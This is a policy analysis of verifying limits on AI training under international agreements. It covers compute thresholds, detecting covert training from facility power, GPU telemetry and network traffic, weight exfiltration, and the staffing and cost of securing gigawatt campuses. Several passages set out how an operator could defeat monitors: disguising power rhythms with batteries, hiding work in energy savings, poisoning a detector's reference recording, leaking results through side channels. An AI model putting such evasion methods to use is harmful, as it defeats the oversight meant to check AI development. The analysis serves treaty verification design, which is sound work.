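Take a hall of 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Software rarely keeps accelerators fully busy, so assume that they work at 40 percent of that rate. In 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, the hall performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^26 operations.

The usual estimate is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so 10^26 operations would train a model of about 1.1 trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The table shows how long the hall would need to reach various legal and proposed limits, and to match the training compute of two models that Scher and colleagues list for comparison.

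| Operations | What the figure refers to | Time in this hall |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring starts under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 | Ban under the same draft | 7 hours |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | 28 hours |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B | 35 hours |
| 10^25 | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 3 days |
| 10^26 | Reporting under a US order revoked in January 2025 | 29 days |

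Ansari puts the doubling time for frontier training at about six months, so the largest training runs of 2026 are probably well above 10^26. This hall would need a few months for a run several times that size. Ansari also points out that the EU and US thresholds rely on developers' self-reported figures, which neither government set up an independent way to check.

Such a run needs very little data from outside the hall. At about four bytes of plain text per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes and fit on a few large drives. The hall performs roughly 200 billion operations for every bit of that text. The operator could load the drives before the inspectors arrived, or bring them in openly for training that the rules allow. A cap of 1 megabit per second on incoming data would make the delivery take 15 years, but it would not affect text already in the hall. No data has to leave during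 the month, and the finished model can stay on a drive.

Training needs even less input when a model generates its own data. A developer can give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding tasks with tests or theorems for a proof checker, and train it on the attempts that succeed. A million problems of a kilobyte each take up one gigabyte. If each accelerator writes 1,000 tokens per second, the hall can produce 15 trillion tokens in under two days. Much of that text would be worthless, but the operator could discard most of it and generate more. The starting model could be an approved one already in the hall.

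### What total power and heat reveal

An outside observer can still measure how much electricity a hall uses and how much heat it gives off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A verifier can learn this way that a data center exists, but Harack and colleagues don't think a state can reliably learn from outside what another state's computers are doing.

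Training tends to use more power than inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an experiment in which training came within about 3 percent of the hardware's rated maximum, while inference stayed about 21 percent below it. In a 200-megawatt hall, that is a difference of 36 megawatts. But an operator can bring the total to almost any figure in between by slowing the chips down or mixing the two kinds of work.

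Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computation could run without making the power reading look suspicious. They assume a perfect meter and a verifier who knows that the declared work ran. Operations use different amounts of energy. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. A hidden 8-bit operation could take as little as 0.51. A cheater can therefore do the declared work with numbers that take less energy to multiply and use the energy saved for hidden work.

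Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The most that a cheater could hide, as a multiple of that capacity, is the smaller of

*h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − *h*).

The first expression is the energy limit, and its 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the power the chip uses when idle. The second is the time limit. Hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, though 8-bit operations run twice as fast. The two limits are equal at *h* = 0.42, where the cheater could hide 1.16 times the chip's capacity.

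That is a worst case in which every condition favors the cheater. When Kimpson and colleagues ran such a deception, they hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without changing the total energy. The worst case falls to 0.059 if the verifier can rerun the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and can assume that the hidden work resembles a real language model and that the chip is never cold. Nobody yet has a deployable way to observe the clock speed, and if the verifier doesn't know it, the worst case stays at about 1 even after rerunning the work.

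Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and do not extend the result to a whole facility. As a rough illustration, though, 5.9 percent of this hall's full capacity over 30 days is 1.5 × 10^25 operations, so even the most favorable figure would allow a secret run above the EU threshold.

### The rhythm of a training run

Training also makes a facility's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm, which is a better clue than the total draw. About once a second, thousands of accelerators calculate together, then pause to exchange corrections. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this pattern in simulated readings from a single meter for a whole facility, because they had no recordings from a real one. They used a technique that sonar operators developed to follow a tone whose pitch drifts.

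The technique detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. It needs at least two readings a second. When each reading averaged the power over a full second, detection fell to 32 percent. Measuring heat would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring electricity, because cooling water would smooth out changes over much longer than a second.

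The researchers then tried eight disguises. Most failed, including adding random pauses, which slowed training badly and hid little. The one that worked was to vary widely how much data each step processed. In its strongest form, this hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the verifier still caught 87 percent of these runs, with about one false alarm per thousand days of honest work. The disguise also increased the computation needed to get the same result, by 93 percent in a test on a very small model. An increase of that size would stretch the month-long run to 58 days.

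A determined state could probably avoid detection better than these figures suggest. The simulated runs had randomly chosen paces, and the hardest to detect ran at roughly one step per second. An operator who knew the technique could choose that pace deliberately. It could also use low-communication training methods, which let groups of accelerators work separately for hundreds of steps. A hundred equal groups, each with its own rhythm, would produce a combined swing only about a tenth as large as if they were synchronized. Kimpson and colleagues did not test this kind of training.

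An operator could also hide swings in power use with a battery bank large enough to charge during each pause and discharge during each burst of calculation, so that the meter outside showed a flat line. This would not slow training, and the operator would have an innocent reason to install the batteries, because power swings from AI training are already a problem for electricity grids. The verifier could respond by moving the meter between the batteries and the racks, but that means putting equipment inside the hall.

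Harmless work can also look like training. Kimpson and colleagues tested their software on five workloads that were not training, including user requests arriving at regular intervals, and it classified each as training at least 97 percent of the time. If the rules allow small training runs, a verifier can't tell from the rhythm alone which run it belongs to or how large that run is.

### Measurements on the chips

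Sensors on the accelerators give a much clearer signal. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. They collected about 117 GPU-hours of data from nine GPU models and alternated between disguising training and improving the detector for five rounds. In the last round, the attackers could study the detector. One attack ran a copy of it and trained only while the copy showed nothing suspicious. Some of these attacks escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time until Rahman and Tajdari retrained the detector on them.

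Their results hold only if the operator can't forge the readings, which would take security hardware that nobody has built yet. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of an H200 GPU and sampling the current 10 million times a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, including an idle GPU. They also tried four ways to disguise training, all of which cut its speed, by 28 to 69 percent. The best one was to train only a small set of added weights and scatter the updates among ordinary answers.

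Both detectors learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the operator's declared work and flagged anything that looked different. This detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, typically within three seconds.

| Study | Measurements | Overall result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
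| Rahman and Tajdari | GPUs' own readings, nine models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current probe on one H200, 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | Same, if the reference recording is honest |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | At least 96% detected | 87% of runs caught within a day |

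The reference recording is the weak point of Kimpson's method. The verifier makes it on the operator's own chips, and the operator may cheat during the recording. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm level reduced detection of one disguised run to zero. That is a minute and a half of training in about half an hour of recording. The detector raised no extra alarms on honest work, so the verifier would have had no sign of the cheating.

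False alarms would also be hard to manage across a whole hall. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. A single alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if this one held, 100,000 accelerators would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. The verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raised them together. That should still catch a large training run, which needs many chips, but it would help a cheater who used only a few at a time.

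### What the timing of traffic reveals

Encryption hides the content of network traffic but not the size and timing of the packets. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) calculates 176 statistics from packet sizes and timings and finds that models answer the same question at recognizably different rates. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a benchmark that averaged 97.7 percent accuracy across models in identifying which one had produced a stream of traffic. It also cites an attack that inferred the topic of 53 percent of an assistant's replies.

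A verifier could use such methods to check whether a hall was serving an unapproved model to the public. They cannot detect secret training, which sends no answers to anyone. Even for public services, they conflict with active wardens, which erase much of the pattern the methods rely on.

The amount of traffic is slightly more informative. If an operator claims that a hall spends all its time answering users, the amount of text leaving it should roughly account for the electricity it uses. But models can also produce long intermediate reasoning that never leaves the hall, and the operator could attribute any unexplained electricity use to that.

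### Results have to leave to be useful

A verifier who controls the exits still limits what the operator gains by cheating, because a model locked in a hall can't earn money from customers or steer a drone. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep a model's weights in one closely monitored data center with strong security.

The reply works well for uses that require sending a lot of data out of the hall. Serving a million secret users with 10,000 tokens of plain text a day each would take nearly 4 megabits per second, hundreds of times more than a 5-kilobit-per-second leak could carry. A drone that has to work without a network link needs its own copy of the weights, and copying a trillion 8-bit weights at 1 megabit per second takes 93 days. A state that wanted AI throughout its economy or army would gain little from a secret model it couldn't take out of the building.

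AI research is different because the operator can use the results on the spot. AI systems in the hall could propose changes to the training method, test them on some of the accelerators, and train their successors with whatever worked. A discovery is also easy to take out of the hall, since a description of a better method may take only a few pages. If the method cut the computation needed for training by a factor of ten, the operator could train an equally capable model elsewhere with a tenth of the chips. Scher and colleagues would restrict such research directly, because better methods allow a more capable model within the same limit on operations. They propose to verify this part of their treaty through interviews, whistleblowers and similar means.

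Short answers are just as hard to contain. The operator might want a flaw in a rival's encryption, the recipe for a new material, or advice on whether the other side is bluffing. Twenty pages of text come to about 60,000 bytes, which would take a minute and a half to send at 5 kilobits per second. Even the magnetic leak from a single GPU, at 133 bits per second, could carry them out in an hour. An official could also walk in, read the answer on a technician's screen and leave. The verifier could keep most people away from screens, but someone has to use them for repairs.

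The operator could also finish a model and keep it until the agreement ends. On the day the state expelled the inspectors, the operator could copy the weights out in 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit link. A stored model would soon fall behind in an open race, but it could stay ahead for years under an agreement that holds everyone else back. A successful treaty would therefore make this kind of cheating more valuable.

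Finding the stored model beforehand would be difficult. If each of the hall's 12,500 servers has 30 terabytes of storage, a one-terabyte model takes up less than three millionths of the total, and once encrypted it looks like random data. Deterrence won't stop a state that already plans to leave, so the verifier's best chance is to detect the training as it happens.

### Which rules a seal can support alone

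The five rules differ in how much the verifier has to know about the computing itself.

| Rule | What a sealed hall can show by itself | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips stay | Nearly everything, after an initial count | Checks of serial numbers during repairs |
| Nobody adds chips | Most of it | Inspection of the building and its deliveries |
| No undeclared data links | Most of it in a new hall, much less in an old one | Inspection during construction; checks for covert signals |
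| Model weights do not leave | Enough only if very little data may leave | For a public service, re-computation of its answers |
| No forbidden training or use | Almost nothing while the hall is running | Records of the work, and a way to check them |

The main exception to the last row is a switched-off hall. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt, and note that an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. Inspectors who know nothing about AI can verify that a hall is computing nothing by sealing the switches, disconnecting the batteries and generators, and feeling whether the pipes are cold.

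A much smaller boundary can also limit training. A group of 128 accelerators working at the rate assumed here would take about six years to reach 10^25 operations and 62 years to reach 10^26. To train a large model in reasonable time, many such groups have to exchange corrections, and the slow links proposed by Scher and Thiergart are meant to prevent that exchange. A boundary around 100,000 accelerators doesn't limit training in this way, because a large training run can make all its exchanges inside it.

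For a large hall that stays in use, the verifier needs what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The operator declares what every chip did, the verifier checks those records against samples of the work and sensors such as power meters, and the two sides work out how much chip time remains unexplained. The agreement is safe if the remainder is too small for a violation. That standard is demanding for a hall with 100,000 accelerators, where leaving 5 percent of one month unexplained would allow 5 × 10^24 operations, about as many as gpt-oss-120B took to train. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations, the verifier would have to account for 99 percent of the hall's work in a month, or more than 99.9 percent if a cheater could spread the run over a year.

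## Surveys of size and cost: secure rooms against gigawatt campuses

A verifier who accounts for every chip's work still needs walls and guards to protect the monitoring instruments. Governments have long built secure rooms, but most are tiny compared with an AI campus. Scaling the methods up would cost less than one might expect, but it would take far more people and time.

### From a single office to 18 buildings

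A SCIF can be one official's office, a conference room, a laboratory, a whole building or part of a ship, according to *Federal Real Property* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO found that the government's central database of SCIFs was incomplete, so there is no reliable average size.

Governments publish even less about classified data centers. The best known is the National Security Agency's complex near Bluffdale, Utah. Press reports from its construction described about 100,000 square feet of computer rooms and 65 megawatts of power. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions, or groups of data centers, for classified American government work, but they do not publish each region's size. In November 2025, Amazon announced plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its government regions. Some of those regions handle unclassified work, so the classified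 part could be much smaller.

AI campuses are easier to measure because they are visible from space. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. In late November 2026, it listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (the power available to the computing equipment alone). The campus figures below come mainly from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Colossus 2*.

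| Facility | Power | Size | Accelerators | From clearing land to first operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical SCIF | Seldom published | One office to a whole building | Usually none | Approval alone takes 6 to 18 months |
| NSA complex, Utah | 65 MW | 100,000 square feet of computer rooms | Secret | About three years |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 8 buildings | About 400,000 | 16 months |
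| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 18 buildings | Nearly 500,000 in the first seven | 16 months |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 2 buildings, with a third under way | At least 440,000 in June 2026 | 8 months, partly in an existing building |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. New Carlisle could therefore easily have 750 megawatts or 1,400, and even 750 would be more than ten times the power of the Utah complex.

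The cost per square foot differs much less. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), from the American consultancy Plante Moran, gives about $500 for a large SCIF and more than $1,000 for many small ones. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) gives a range of $350 to $1,000. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation puts one Abilene building of 484,960 square feet at $292 million, or about $600 per square foot, which is far too little to include the computers.

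If SCIF construction added a full $500 per square foot to that building, the extra $240 million would be about 6 percent of the $3.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a building with its computers installed. The actual increase should be smaller, because the SCIF price includes ordinary walls and floors that the builders need anyway. TEMPEST shielding for the thick power cables and coolant pipes could raise it again, and nobody has published a price for such shielding at this scale.

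### Racks and enclosures in one gigawatt

An estimate of the cost of guarding a gigawatt campus can start with the power each rack uses. Epoch AI quotes a company filing in which 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators use about 210 megawatts and the same number of newer GB300s use 220. With 72 accelerators to a rack, that is 137 to 144 kilowatts per rack. At 140 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt can power about 7,100 racks, which hold some 510,000 accelerators. These counts are slightly high because network and storage equipment uses some of the power.

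*Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, seems to contradict this. It lists 500 racks and 25 megawatts for each Abilene data hall, or only 50 kilowatts per rack. But each building has four such halls, and Epoch AI thinks the first building holds about 50,000 GB200s, which would fill only about 700 of its 2,000 rack positions. The other positions presumably hold network and storage equipment or are empty.

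The 7,100 racks make about 890 of MIRI's eight-rack groups. At MIRI's estimate of $35,000 to $150,000 per group, shielded enclosures for the campus would cost between $31 million and $134 million. Enclosing every rack position at Abilene's density would take about 2,500 enclosures and cost up to $375 million. Epoch AI's figures for all three campuses work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt, so the highest enclosure estimate is about 1 percent of the campus's cost.

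### Guards, witnesses and escorts

MIRI's price range does not include staff. The estimate below assumes a gigawatt campus of ten buildings like those at Abilene. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for leave and illness. The estimate assumes each employee costs $300,000 a year, the figure used earlier for resident inspectors at a loading dock.

| Task | On duty at once | Employees | Cost per year |
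|---|---|---|---|
| Two guards at each building | 20 | 100 | $30 million |
| Campus gate, loading docks and perimeter | 12 | 60 | $18 million |
| Watching cameras and alarms | 4 | 20 | $6 million |
| Witnessing repairs | 5 | 25 | $7.5 million |
| Inspecting samples, seals and records | Day shifts | 30 | $9 million |
| Operator's escorts for witnesses and inspectors | 5, plus day shifts | 55 | $16.5 million |
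| Total | | 290 | $87 million |

The number of witnesses depends on the repair rate. If 5 percent of the accelerators fail each year, the campus needs about 70 swaps a day. At 90 minutes each, these swaps keep four or five witnesses busy around the clock. The other rows are guesses about what a cautious verifier would want.

Guarding the doors is the largest item, so the total depends heavily on the layout. Posting two guards at each of the 40 data halls instead of at each building would add 300 people. Larger buildings would need fewer guards. Crusoe (2026), the company developing the Abilene site, plans two more buildings there with 336 megawatts of computing each. Three buildings of that size would total about a gigawatt and need 30 door guards instead of 100.

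Searching everyone who enters looks manageable. Microsoft (2026) says nearly 550 full-time employees support its first data center at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. If all of them passed a checkpoint four times a day and each search took two minutes, the searches would take 73 hours of staff time a day, or about three people on duty around the clock. Shift changes would need more people to keep queues short.

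The resident team would cost $87 million a year. That would exceed the cost of the cheapest of the eight-rack enclosures in a little over four months and the most expensive in about 18 months, but it is only about 0.2 percent of the campus's $38 billion price. Network taps, cameras and destructive inspection of racks would add to the cost, but an operator spending $38 billion could afford the team.

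Finding the people would be harder. A one-gigawatt campus would need slightly more people than the roughly 275 inspectors the IAEA deploys worldwide. That total includes door guards, a job IAEA inspectors do not do, but the camera watchers, witnesses and inspectors alone come to 75, more than a quarter of the IAEA's number. Extending the estimate to all 15.7 gigawatts on Epoch AI's list gives about 4,600 people, of whom nearly 1,200 would do the verifier's specialist work. These are minimum figures, because even a small site needs a guarded gate.

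### Watching thousands of builders

Monitoring the construction would need far more people, but only for a short time. ENR reported 2,785 workers at Abilene in July 2025 and expected a peak of nearly 5,000. By November, Crusoe said 7,000 skilled workers were on site every day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. At the ratio the Soviets used in Washington, 30 supervisors for every 100 workers, the site would need about 1,500 supervisors for ENR's expected peak and 2,100 for Crusoe's figure. This one site would therefore need five to eight times as many people as the IAEA's inspectorate.

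The cost of supervising construction depends on the hours worked. ENR reports about 2.75 million hours of work on the first two Abilene buildings by May 2025, before either opened. At that rate, building a gigawatt of capacity would take at least 13 million hours. That scale is plausible, since Microsoft (2025) expected about 12.1 million hours for its Wisconsin data centers. Supervising 13 million hours at the Soviet ratio would take about 2,200 person-years and cost roughly $670 million, nearly eight times the annual cost of the resident team. Supervision at the ratio the Americans used in Moscow, which failed, would cost about $80 million.

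DPR Construction, which manages the Abilene project, enclosed each of the first two buildings in less than eight weeks, using 672 wall panels it had made elsewhere. Monthly visits like the IAEA's to Rokkasho would be too infrequent for that pace, and someone would also have to watch the panel factory. The crew that finishes hall A moves to hall C while another goes from B to D, so inspectors would have to follow work in several halls at once.

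The 32 halls are nearly identical. "If you take 20 steps, you've seen the entire data hall," John Arcello, who leads the project for DPR, told ENR. The builders used only four types of exterior panel and two types of underground conduit rack. Inspectors could therefore check the first hall thoroughly, scan it, and look for differences in the other 31. The electrical contractor also avoided installing the many spare conduits that data center owners often request and never use, so inspectors have fewer conduits to trace and seal.

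This repetition should let a verifier use far fewer people than the Soviet ratio implies, with most of them present when the builders lay conduits and close walls. If a fifth of the working hours needed supervision at the Soviet ratio, the cost would fall to about $130 million. No one has tested how small that share could safely be.

### The cost of waiting

Slow approval could cost more than the guards, enclosures and construction supervisors combined. Before a SCIF can be used, an accrediting official has to review the design, inspect the site and see the results of tests for sound and radio leaks. Plante Moran says this usually takes 6 to 18 months, not counting planning and construction. In early 2025, Area Development warned that new rules could extend an existing 12-to-18-month wait to 24 to 36 months.

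AI companies work much faster. In its data on campus growth, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating about 150 days after builders finish its roof, unless the power or cooling is late. Even the quickest of these accreditations takes longer.

At MIRI's price of $4 million per rack, the computers in a gigawatt campus cost about $29 billion. If they lose their value evenly over four years, each idle month costs about $600 million, enough to pay the resident team for nearly seven years. A six-month wait would cost $3.6 billion.

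An operator could reduce the number of chips sitting idle during accreditation by ordering them later or opening one hall at a time, but it would still be months behind competitors that had not waited. The record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 3.5 during an 18-month accreditation.

The loss would matter less under a treaty that made every country, including rivals, wait equally long. The verifier could also inspect each hall during construction and finish soon after the builders, but the inspectors would have to be ready before construction starts, which is hard to arrange.

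### Few enough sites to guard?

Supporters of monitoring can point out that a small number of sites hold a large share of the world's AI chips. By September 2026, Epoch AI had recorded 86 sites that together held an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing capacity. Ownership is even more concentrated, so a government could reach the owners of most of the chips by contacting five companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

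At the rate in the table, staff for all 15.7 gigawatts would cost about $1.4 billion a year. That is several times what the IAEA spends on safeguards, but little compared with the nearly $600 billion cost of the buildings and computers. Cost is therefore a weak argument against a treaty that covers only the largest sites.

But the same 44 percent means that more than half of the capacity was elsewhere. Epoch AI generally includes a site only if it will have at least about 100 megawatts when complete, and it warns that smaller sites are harder to find. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 51,000 accelerators. At the speed per accelerator assumed earlier for a hall of 100,000, they could perform 10^26 operations in less than two months, so a cheater would not need one of the famous campuses.

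Concentration also helps less if most of the chips are not used for frontier models, which Epoch AI estimates is probably true of AI computing overall. The guards at a large campus would spend much of their time protecting records of ordinary work, such as recommending videos or answering customers' questions. The verifier could not ignore those chips, because an operator could switch them to forbidden training.

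The burden would fall unevenly on rival states. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest known AI data centers, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A treaty based on large sites would probably put many more Chinese inspectors in the United States than American inspectors in China. It would therefore start with an imbalance like the one in the last years of monitoring at Votkinsk.

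### What to copy from secure buildings

The strongest argument against copying SCIF practice is its effect on labor. Plante Moran says that everyone who works on a SCIF must be a US citizen and that some roles need higher clearances, which limits the choice of contractors. The Abilene campus has about 90 subcontractors. Its electrical contractor alone had more than 1,200 people on site, recruited from California to Maine. Applying SCIF hiring rules to all of them would shrink the pool of workers and slow construction without reassuring a foreign verifier.

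Some of the rules for secure rooms, such as those on sound insulation against eavesdroppers, are unnecessary for a treaty. The useful rules require an approved plan before work starts, people to watch as the walls are closed up, few openings, and a record of who went in.

A verifier could use that shorter list without waiting for each hall to be accredited as a SCIF. Only the isolated checking room would need to meet the full SCIF standard. This looks affordable and fast enough for new campuses, but it would still require hundreds of trained people per gigawatt, and training them would take years. The IAEA has had more than six decades to build its inspectorate, which is still smaller than the team in the table.

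### American plans for high-security AI data centers

The US government has started to write security standards for AI data centers, but they do not yet cover the building itself. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security sites. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published on July 27 as SP 800-239, is a first step. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for gaps.

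Their draft covers the computers, storage and networks. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a "correlative initiative". Those are most of the things a verifier would have to inspect to seal a hall. The draft does discuss training spread across several data centers, which is relevant to a treaty. But it focuses on the risk that outsiders could intercept traffic between sites, rather than on a verifier's concern that the operator is sending undeclared traffic.

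The guidance is voluntary. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein expects it may still become part of government contracts, as earlier NIST standards did. Comments closed on September 25, and NIST's page for the draft lists no later version.

NIST has begun to discuss the buildings. The program for its workshop on July 22 and 23 (NIST, 2026) included a session on construction, power, and physical and personnel security. Tomlinson, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, presented a framework for a wider standard. Luis Cosio of the SL5 group presented "AI705", an adaptation of the SCIF rules to AI data centers. AI705 is the closest match so far to what a sealed hall would need, but a workshop talk is far from a rule that builders have to follow.

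The SL5 group wants AI companies to be capable of its highest level of security by 2028 or 2029. It has about 100 technical participants, including security engineers from leading AI companies. Its contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that this level may need updated SCIF rules and additions for AI. They leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

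NIST and the SL5 group are trying to protect American companies from foreign spies, and neither has published a procedure for letting a foreign inspector in. A company that followed their advice would have fewer openings, better records and escorts who know the job. This would save a verifier some work, but it would also give the company stronger grounds for refusing entry.

Construction is moving faster than the standards. Epoch AI expects the five largest planned campuses to be complete by the end of 2028. The biggest, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in spring 2028. If a building standard arrives in 2028 or 2029, contractors will already have poured the floors and buried the conduits at all five.
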